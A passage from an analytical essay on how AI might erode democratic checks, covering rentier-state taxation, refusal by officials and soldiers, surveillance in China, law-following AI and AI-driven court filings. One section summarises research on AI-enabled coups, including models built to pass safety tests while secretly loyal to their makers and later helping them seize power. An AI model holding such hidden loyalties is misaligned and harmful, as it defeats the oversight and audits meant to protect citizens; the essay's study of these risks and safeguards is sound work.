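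Andersen and Ross think the change came from who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western oil companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' local operations or forced better terms on them, mostly in the 1970s, and began to collect the profits. The timing supports this explanation, but oil prices also jumped in 1973 and 1979, so it is hard to separate the effect of control from the effect of wealth.

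The evidence is therefore fairly good that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), which reviews later research, reaches a similar conclusion. The pattern is not universal, however. Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without.

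### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Strong democracies seem to have coped well with oil. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. It saved the proceeds in a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. A commenter on the forum post of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference. That objection is right about the two countries, but Masi and Ricciuti's broader comparison also suggests that institutions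 matter.

Norway is still only a partial precedent. Its history suggests that an established democracy can gain a large new source of income and remain democratic. But the Norwegian government has always needed its taxpayers, because most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, so its experience is not evidence of what would happen to a democracy that raised almost nothing from its citizens' work.

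AI income also differs from oil income in that it goes first to private firms, whereas many oil governments own the oil company. A democracy has to pass a law to tax those firms. Voters without jobs would have a strong interest in such a law and could elect people to pass it, so Drago and Laine's incentive argument is weakest where elections still work. But the firms' owners would have an equally strong interest in blocking the tax, and a government that relied on a handful of AI companies for much of its budget might fear their departure more than it feared its voters.

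Few countries could become rentier states this way, because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A country that rents machine labour from abroad would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s, with foreign firms taking most of the profit. Its government would struggle to pay for services, but it would not have a large independent income that allowed it to ignore its people.

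Companies might also want the public to have money, because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy where the owners of advanced technology control policy. AI destroys the skilled jobs that supported a middle class, so most people can afford only necessities. Suppose people buy products in a fixed order of need, and each person earns $100, enough for ten products at $10 each. If each product costs $5 to make, a one-third tax on profits would fund a basic income of $20 each, and people could then buy 12. The maker of the twelfth product would support the tax, because without it he would have no customers.

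When owners in Saint-Paul's model lobby for the tax rate they want, makers of the first ten products oppose redistribution because people buy from them anyway. These firms win, so there is no redistribution. Even in the more generous result, people receive an income but have no power over it, because the owners decide how much to pay. Drago and Laine doubt that owners would need ordinary customers at all, because owners could trade land, energy and machines with each other.

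### Lost revenue and lost dependence

A government's revenue can grow even as it depends less on workers, or fall while it still depends on them. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60, and the government taxes their income at 40% and all other income at 15%. It collects 24 from workers' income and 6 from other income, so work supplies 80% of its total revenue of 30.

If automation cuts the labour share to 40% and the economy does not grow, the government collects 16 from work and 9 from other income, so its revenue falls to 25. If national income grows to 150 instead, the government collects 24 from work and 13.5 from other income, and its revenue rises to 37.5. Work supplies 64% of the revenue in both cases, so growth makes up the lost revenue without restoring the government's dependence on workers.

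Higher taxes on machine income can reduce the state's dependence on taxes from work. In the case without growth, the government could bring its revenue back to 30 by raising the tax rate on machine income from 15% to about 23%. Taxes on work would then supply only 53% of revenue.

Figures for the European Union are not far from this example's starting point. According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), member states took 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income in 2023, when the labour share was 51.9%. Labour taxes therefore raised about 19% of value added and capital taxes about 9%, so labour supplied roughly two-thirds of their combined revenue, which excludes consumption taxes. The split is harder to see in the United States, where a single income tax covers both wages and dividends, but Acemoglu and two co-authors argued in 2020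 that the American system also favours capital over labour and that this has led firms to automate too much.

Bastani and colleagues use the European figures to simulate a wave of automation in which machines take over a further 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of tasks in public services such as health and education. Each newly automated task costs 20% less at first. The economy grows by 12%, but if public services expand as much as people want, the deficit widens by 0.87% of value added because income shifts towards capital, which governments tax less than labour. The increase ranges from 0.41% in Luxembourg to 1.43% in Slovakia, where the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital is much wider.

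If governments keep services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of value added instead. They could expand services by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want 11.3%. Automation on this scale does not bankrupt governments, but it leaves them with a familiar argument about taxes and spending. However, the simulation assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so it leaves out the cost of supporting the unemployed. Its main case also assumes that residents own the machines. When foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit widens even with services frozen, because much of the income leaves the country untaxed.

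The same simulation implies that European governments would depend only slightly less on workers for tax revenue. The labour share falls to about 47%, and the share of labour and capital taxes that comes from work drops from about 67% to 63%. Governments would still have nearly as much reason to want productive workers as they do now, so the rentier argument applies only if automation happens on a far larger scale.

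### What the proposed remedies would fix

Governments could try to stay dependent on workers by taxing them more heavily, but this has a limit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

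Here α (alpha) is capital's share of income, and ε (epsilon) measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing work is about 46% of national income when workers receive 60% of that income, but less than 10% when they receive 10%, so a highly automated state would have to raise its money from other sources.

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. The tax might be 10% of what a customer pays to use a model. The government of the country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without AI companies would benefit, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens that AI companies report. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway has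 done with oil companies, or demand access to the model.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable outside checks don't exist yet and that firms could avoid the tax by running models on their own hardware. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They therefore suggest that a group of countries introduce the tax together.

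Even a tax that nobody could avoid might raise little. A professional who charges $1,000 for a job pays $400 at a 40% tax rate. If a machine does the job for $30, a 10% token tax raises $3, and the rate would have to exceed 1,300% to replace the lost $400. The government would recover some of the lost revenue by taxing profits or whatever customers buy with the money they save. Irwin and colleagues also propose exempting AI services that businesses buy from each other, to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption could cover much of the AI use that replaces workers.

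Supporters of a token tax, a tax on AI use, worry that states living on AI revenue will stop caring about their citizens, and they want the tax in place before that happens. The tax would address lost revenue, but it would raise money whether or not citizens worked, so it would not by itself keep the state dependent on their work. It would preserve that dependence only if it made AI expensive enough for employers to keep people on.

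A general consumption tax would probably be a better source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption as long as people remain the main consumers, because this doesn't discourage saving or investment. The tax would also reach machine owners whenever they spent their profits. But it would not make a government dependent on people who live on benefits. If the state pays someone $100 and takes back $20 in tax when they spend it, that person still costs the state $80.

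Some reforms aim to keep people in work. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) recommends removing the tax advantage of machines over employees, as part of a wider effort to stop inequality and weak democracy from reinforcing each other. In the example above, a government that taxed all income at 30% would collect 30 at either labour share, as long as national income stayed at 100. The share of revenue from work would still fall from 60% to 40%. If equal tax treatment led firms to automate less, it would help protect both total revenue and the share that comes from work.

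If automation went much further, who owned the machines would matter more than how governments taxed work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect almost all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0.75 for American wealth and more than 0.9 for the ownership of listed shares. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the most promising remedies spread the income from capital widely. A government could tax capital to pay for a basic income, or give everyone a stake in the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital.

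A basic income and universal basic capital could both make incomes more equal. A basic income passes through the treasury, so a later government could cut it in any budget. With universal basic capital, people receive the dividends directly, and the government has to tax those dividends. Suppose national income is 150, labour income is 60, and ordinary households own a third of the capital. At the original tax rates, they pay 24 on their wages and 4.5 on their dividends, which is 76% of the total revenue of 37.5. If they owned no capital, they would pay 64%.

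A state investment fund would make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such funds among current proposals, along with a plan by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for AI companies to pay a tax in shares, making the public a part-owner. The shares could raise a lot of money if the companies did well. But if the government controlled them and spent the dividends, it could rely on that income instead of taxes from its citizens, much as an oil state relies on oil revenue.

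Household share ownership is not a perfect substitute for work as a source of leverage over the state either, because a government can seize shares by decree but can't force skilled workers to do their jobs well. Citizens who lived on dividends would need courts to protect their property and officials to refuse to carry out unlawful seizures.

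## Whether officials and soldiers could still refuse orders

A government that wants to seize its citizens' shares, rig an election or jail its opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists, police officers to make the arrests and election officials to sign the false results. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, warn the victims or talk to a journalist. This check doesn't depend on how much the wider economy needs workers, so a country could keep it after automating most private jobs, or lose it while nearly everyone still had a job.

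### How refusal has worked

In September 2000, Slobodan Milošević tried to stay on as president of Yugoslavia after losing an election. On 5 October opposition supporters poured into Belgrade, the police largely gave up trying to stop them, and Milošević conceded the next day. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth said that scholars often cite Serbia's case and that large crowds matter because they can cause such shifts in loyalty.

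Civil servants can obstruct a takeover too. When rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor, many ministry officials refused to work for him and the coup collapsed in less than a week. Workers also held a general strike, so it is hard to say how much the officials achieved by themselves.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They partly attribute the difference to defection, which they define as withdrawing support from the government, for example when soldiers or civil servants stop obeying orders. A soldier who surrenders to armed rebels may be killed, but an unarmed crowd poses no such threat. Violence against unarmed people is also harder to justify, so it can turn a ruler's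 own supporters against him.

Chenoweth later wrote for openDemocracy that defections by security forces had greatly raised the chances of success across a set of more than 100 campaigns. That finding may overstate the effect of defections, because soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler who already looks beaten.

In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) describe the earlier evidence that nonviolence causes defection as limited and mixed, partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns.

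Shirking works only if superiors can't see it. A police officer can avoid acting against a crowd by reporting that the street was empty or by arriving after the crowd has gone. Software that monitors every officer's location and camera footage could expose this, so AI might weaken officers' ability to resist orders before it replaces any of them.

Rulers have long tried to prevent defection, with varying success. A 2020 study by Christoph Dworschak, summarised by Peace Science Digest, found that security forces defect less when a government divides them into specialised units. In an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76% with minimal specialisation to 14% with a moderate amount. But *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that defection was more likely where rulers had used many different measures to protect themselves from coups. The two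 studies measure different things, and a ruler who divides the army to prevent a coup may also leave some units resentful. None of this research tests the effect of AI, and even the dataset in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues 2026) ends well before current AI systems existed.

### Why partial automation could be enough

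Machines weaken the check by reducing the number of people whose refusal matters. Suppose an operation fails unless staff and machines together complete at least a share q of the planned work, and machines do a share m of it. Refusals stop the operation only if the share of staff who refuse is greater than

(1 − q) / (1 − m)

If q, the share of the work that must be done for the operation to succeed, is 70% and machines do none of it, the operation fails when more than 30% of staff refuse. If machines do half the work, more than 60% of staff have to refuse for it to fail. Once machines do 70% of the work, the operation succeeds even if all the remaining staff refuse.

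This assumes that machines can do every part of the job. If only human technicians can restart the servers, a handful of them could stop everything by refusing. But a ruler can choose, reward and watch 50 technicians much more carefully than 10,000 police officers.

In the civil service, replacement could start with software that drafts decisions for officials to sign. Officials could still refuse, but someone who signs 200 drafts a day may not notice one they would have refused. The software could then decide routine cases, with staff seeing only the exceptions. Eventually a minister could change a rule for everyone without needing officials to apply it, and perhaps without anyone outside the minister's office knowing.

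When Bullock and colleagues examined the US government's AI inventory, the uses it listed were still near the start of this path. AI agents have improved quickly since then, so some offices may have gone further.

Police work involves finding people and physically handling them, and AI is much better at the first. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) report in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs instead of patrolling. This is good evidence that AI can replace some police work. But the purchasing records end in 2019, and departments that hire fewer recruits still need officers to make arrests and guard prisoners.

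Armies would probably take longest to automate fully. A remotely piloted drone removes a soldier from the battlefield, but its pilot can still refuse to fire. If one operator supervised 50 drones that chose their own targets, far fewer people would be able to refuse. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones on a huge scale but still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so armies remain far from this point. No country could hold its capital using machines without human troops.

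### Coups without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become easier. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that pass safety tests but are secretly loyal to them and later help them take over. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that outperforms everyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

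The argument assumes that AI will become good enough to replace the people a coup needs, and that governments will give it real authority, including over weapons. Neither is certain. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every human task by 2047 and of automating every occupation by 2116. AI could therefore be able to do these jobs decades before it is used to do them, though rivalry between countries might push armies to adopt it sooner than they would like.

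Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. If the main reason is that plotters can't find enough willing soldiers, this record will become less reassuring as machines replace soldiers. But politicians and generals are also restrained by shared habits and beliefs, which AI would not remove. 80,000 Hours also notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, because they persuaded other units not to intervene. A small machine force might therefore succeed long before an army was fully automated, if human soldiers stood aside.

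Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, check models for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable models. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

These safeguards seem more likely to stop a rogue company executive than a head of government. A president can order an outside audit of a company's model but may control the agency that hires the auditors. If one company is far ahead of the rest, outsiders may also lack the tools to find a hidden loyalty in its models. The safeguards are therefore most useful if legislatures and courts put them in place early, while a leader still needs human staff to remove them.

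### Facial recognition and unrest in China

AI can also prevent situations in which police officers have to decide whether to obey an order to fire on a crowd. If the authorities use it to identify organisers early and frighten others into staying at home, the crowd may never gather.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition had this effect in China. From GDELT, a database built from news reports, they collected 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. They then compared these with local governments' purchasing records. Local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

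Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Combinations of conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility helped predict where unrest would break out, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers checked whether weather that usually favoured unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of AI.

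A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies, which suggests that the result did not just reflect better-run local government.

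The evidence is good but not conclusive. No one could control the weather, but agencies could choose where to buy AI. The basic estimate of the one-quarter effect is also fairly imprecise and is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. News reports might understate unrest where agencies bought more AI, if those agencies also became better at silencing reporters. But censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

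"AI-tocracy" finds that repression helped China's AI industry grow, though it does not claim that the country's political stability rests mainly on AI. Two years after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and was three times as likely to start exporting. The technology can therefore spread to governments that could not have developed it themselves.

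### What rulers can learn from AI

Dictators also need people to tell them what is happening, but frightened people tend to report what dictators want to hear. A governor may hide a failed harvest, and citizens may praise a policy they hate. If AI could gather the facts directly, a dictator would depend less on local officials and might govern better.

Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about central planning in 1945. He wrote that no planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that can be shared and by letting headquarters process much more of that data.

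Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns the assets with one whose local managers own them. Let N be the number of local units and K the number that headquarters can process. λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the units, and α (alpha) is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certainly better when

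λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 units and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process 50 of them, coordination has to make effort about 2.4 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, about 1.2 times as valuable is enough.

In the 1980s, long before modern AI, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". A government could run its district offices the same way, and their staff would then make fewer decisions and have fewer chances to resist orders.

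But the model describes firms that want to produce more, whereas a dictator may prefer loyal officials to efficient ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say some decisions may stay local because the data do not cover rare situations or the law requires a human to decide. And they assume a company can record local knowledge accurately, but people in a dictatorship have good reasons to falsify it.

Censorship could make an AI adviser badly wrong. Suppose citizens write a million posts, of which 100,000 complain about food prices, and censors delete 90,000 of the complaints. A model trained on the remaining posts will find complaints in about 1% of them instead of 10%. The government could give the model the deleted posts, but not the ones that people were too afraid to write. Engineers might also train the model to flatter the leader because they are afraid to deliver one that contradicts him.

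Rulers can reduce this problem by allowing some bad news to be reported. Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and cite an argument that such news helps the central government learn what local officials are hiding. But if facial recognition prevents the protests, the government loses that source of information too.

Rulers will probably learn more from AI about what people do than about what they think. Cameras can count the lorries leaving a grain store whatever the governor says, but they can't show whether a cheering crowd is sincere. A ruler with good cameras and bad advice could find opponents very effectively without understanding why there were so many. That misunderstanding might eventually bring down the government, but it would not protect the people already arrested.

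### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents replace officials, designers could try to make the agents refuse illegal orders too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. They base this on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits fraud for an employer is personally responsible for breaking the law, which makes it harder for employers to profit from crimes they delegate. An AI agent has no such responsibility, so designers would have to make it behave as if it did.

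A machine that reliably followed the law could be a stronger check on a ruler than a human official, because the ruler could not sway it with bribes or with threats to a job or family. If every police system ran on the same model, training that model properly to refuse unlawful orders would stop such an order everywhere at once.

The same uniformity is dangerous if the ruler can change the model. A government facing 10,000 reluctant officers has to persuade, threaten or replace many of them, and others will notice. If a single model does the officers' work, one update might be enough. Law-following AI therefore protects citizens only if the ruler can't retrain or replace it without the consent of an independent body, such as a court or a legislature.

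It also matters whose reading of the law the machine follows. A government that controls parliament can legalise what it wants to do, and one that controls the courts can have judges declare its orders lawful. Human soldiers sometimes refuse a legal order because they find it monstrous, but a machine trained only to follow the law would carry it out. The company that designs the machine could add moral limits, but it would then be deciding which of an elected government's lawful orders the machine obeys.

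Companies might not build AI systems that can refuse orders unless governments require it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone found a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not done so. It calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

### When dividing control helps

Splitting control among agencies and suppliers could make a takeover harder, depending on how many of them the ruler would need. Suppose three forces would each independently obey an unlawful order with a probability of 80%. If the ruler needs all three, the chance of success is about 51%. If any one of them is enough, it is more than 99%. A democracy should therefore require several bodies to approve the use of force at home, instead of creating several forces that can each act alone.

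The forces would also have to be independent in practice. Three agencies that buy from different suppliers gain little if all the suppliers use the same underlying model, because one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect them all. Dividing an institution can also protect a ruler instead of citizens, since Dworschak found that specialised units were less likely to defect.

### Discretion in the wrong hands

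Officials' freedom to refuse orders does not always protect democracy, because they can refuse good orders as well as bad ones. In the American South, county registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 curbed the practice. During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, Germany's army command refused to send troops against the rebels, so the elected government fled Berlin.

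In a more recent example, Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president, after huge protests in 2013. Security forces killed hundreds of his supporters the following month. Chenoweth used the case in openDemocracy to argue that real political change does not always follow when security forces switch sides.

Machines that followed the law could prevent some of these abuses. A system that applied the same test to every voter would have stopped registrars from discriminating, and an army of machines that obeyed the constitution could not have deposed Morsi. In countries where the army is the greatest threat to elections, automating parts of it under the control of several civilian bodies might make democracy safer. Countries with loyal armies and strong leaders have more to lose from automation, because it would replace the people most likely to refuse a leader's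 orders.

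## Courts and agencies when filing costs almost nothing

Citizens can challenge the government without waiting for officials to refuse bad orders. They can sue, complain to an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies), request documents under freedom of information laws or object to a proposed regulation. These procedures are open to almost everyone, but governments staffed them only for the number of people who normally used them, which was small partly because using them took time and skill.

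AI removes much of the effort of filing a document, but not the effort of reading it. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting submissions after AI-written stories pushed them to about five times their usual number. Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that US federal courts can't stop accepting filings in this way, and that only Congress can add judges.

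### Who files when filing is cheap

Suppose people bring a claim whenever they expect to gain more than they spend. If p is the chance of winning, V the prize and c the cost of filing, they file when

p × V > c, or p > c / V

If a successful claim pays $10,000 and filing costs $2,000 in time and advice, the claim needs more than a 20% chance of success to be worth filing. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $20, that threshold falls to 0.2%, so people would gain on average even from claims that fail 99 times in 100.

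A filing fee restores part of the barrier. Filing a civil case in US federal court costs $405, which raises the total cost with a chatbot to $425 and the threshold to 4.25%. That is still far below the 24% the same person would have needed when the work cost $2,000 on top of the fee. The fee is now nearly all of the cost, so whoever sets it has much more control over who files. Courts can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, and ombudsmen usually charge nothing, so in those cases the threshold stays close to zero.

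Cheap filing also brings in strong claims that used to be too small to pursue. Someone with a 90% chance of recovering $1,500 can expect $1,350 on average, so the case is worth bringing if it costs $425 but not if it costs $2,000. The average strength of claims could therefore rise or fall as costs drop, depending on whether high costs had been deterring more small, strong claims or more large, weak ones.

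People also act on how likely they think they are to win, and a chatbot can make them too optimistic. Justice Adam Hatcher is president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on disputes between workers and employers. In a February 2026 talk reported by Dynamic Business, he described an exercise, lasting less than ten minutes, in which a chatbot responded to a dismissal story that was at least partly invented. It suggested that the worker could realistically expect between $15,000 and $40,000.

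### How a small rise becomes a long wait

Offices slow down well before they reach full capacity. Suppose an office can finish an average of 100 cases a month, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion, in months, is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a month, the average wait is a twentieth of a month, or about a day and a half. With 95 arrivals, it is a fifth of a month, or about six days. An increase of less than a fifth in arrivals makes the average wait four times as long, even for people with excellent claims. Above 100 arrivals a month, the backlog grows without limit. At 110, the office falls behind by another 120 cases every year until it hires staff, works faster or turns people away.

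The model illustrates the pattern but doesn't predict actual waiting times, because real lawsuits take months while both sides gather evidence. Longer filings can have the same effect as extra ones. If each case takes 38% more work, an office that used to finish 100 cases a month can finish only about 72, so it falls behind even with 80 new cases a month.

US federal agencies already receive more freedom of information requests than they can handle. According to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*, they received 1,707,197 requests that year, up 13.7% from the year before. They processed a record 1,635,055, about 72,000 fewer than they received. These totals don't show how many people used AI to write their requests.

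### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

The most detailed evidence comes from the US federal courts. Shah and Levy examined records of more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The share of pro se cases, in which people represent themselves, stayed at around 11% for almost two decades, then rose from 11.4% in fiscal year 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

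Pro se cases, which people file without a lawyer, averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, which suggests that most of the new filers would not otherwise have sued. Alternatively, some people may have dropped their lawyers while a similar number of others hired one.

Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. The number of cases brought by people without lawyers ("pro se") roughly doubled, while slightly fewer defendants represented themselves. Growth was concentrated in types of case that people often already brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights claims, and the pro se share barely changed in complex areas such as patents. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one court's rules can't explain the rise.

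Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the items in a court's log of every filing, order and hearing in a case. They had full logs for 54 of the 94 federal districts, with 46 million entries. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158% more entries per court in the first 180 days of each case than before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case also rose, by 23%.

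So far, cases are not taking longer. About the same share of pro se cases finish within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff have absorbed the extra work, perhaps by working longer hours or spending less time on each document.

To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy took a random sample of 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year from 2019 to 2026. Some were filed by lawyers and some by people without one. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample probably understates AI use by people without lawyers, because their cases are underrepresented in the archive it came from, which attorneys, journalists and researchers help to fill.

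This evidence does not prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no group of similar people without them for comparison. Shah and Levy do not claim a causal effect, only that the pattern is hard to explain if AI played no part. They also could not determine whether the people who used AI would have sued without it.

### Other explanations for the increase

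Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked the economy and national politics. Filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and American households were falling further behind on their debts. The response also points to an earlier increase in the pro se share, from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which Shah and Levy treat as part of a stable period.

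Debt doesn't explain this increase very well. Lenders sue people who can't pay, so more debt cases would probably have meant more defendants without lawyers, but there were slightly fewer. Hardship could still have led more people to sue employers or landlords.

Politics may explain more of the rise in pro se filings, those made without a lawyer. By October 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who might once have relied on government lawyers may have sued on their own. But about 45% of the rise above the old average had already happened by September 2024, before the new administration took office.

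Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag writing by people who are not native English speakers. It objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly eases that concern but doesn't show how many AI-written complaints it missed. The rise in pro se lawsuits comes from court records and doesn't depend on the detector.

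Australia has had a similar increase under a different government and legal system. The Fair Work Commission used to receive a little over 30,000 applications a year. It received 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and about 44,000 the next year, and its president, Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 the year after that, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). In a speech quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he said the "only reasonable inference" was that AI had caused the increase, partly because so many applications contained the same AI-generated language.

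The law firm HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers another possible explanation, that new labour laws had widened the commission's powers. Hatcher answered that the growth came from traditional claims such as unfair dismissal. His account is one judge's reading of his own caseload, but it makes a purely American explanation less likely. AI is probably a substantial cause of the increase in both countries, though nobody has measured how much it contributed.

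### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found that among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose only from about 60% to 63%. That share would be expected to rise much more if AI mainly encouraged hopeless lawsuits. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

The totals changed much more. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement, compared with about three dismissals per settlement before. The new cases seem to be about as strong as the old ones, but the old ones were not strong. A settlement is also not always a victory, because a defendant may pay a small sum to get rid of a bad claim.

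Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found a clearer difference by looking at how people wrote their complaints. He scored 12,842 pro se complaints, from civil rights cases and other cases under federal statutes, on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, those that scored highly after ChatGPT's release contained about 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the rest.

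The extra citations did not lead to better results. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the high-scoring ones and 8.4% of the rest. Only 47 high-scoring cases got that far, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has given people "access to drafting" without giving them equal access to a remedy.

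These results are compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found. High-scoring complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases in the comparison, so their higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by just over one percentage point, which is easy to miss in national figures.

These results don't show that AI made the complaints worse. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer will take their case. Users may also have less experience, since 79% of the high-scoring complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. The score misses people who use AI only for advice and flags some who write in a similar style without it. Many of the latest cases are still open.

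James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, DC, told Law360 that AI had made filings by people representing themselves more coherent but sometimes longer and more convoluted. The only invented citations he had seen came from lawyers. Judge Wilson, a Washington state judge, told Law360 that people who once filed one or two motions could now file ten in 20 minutes. She would prefer two or three pages about what happened and what the person wants.

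Some of the increase comes from people who abuse the courts. California added more than twice as many names to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as in 2022. However, the large share of newcomers in Cohen-Sasson's sample suggests that serial litigants did not file most of the AI-assisted lawsuits.

### Complaints, information requests and comments on rules

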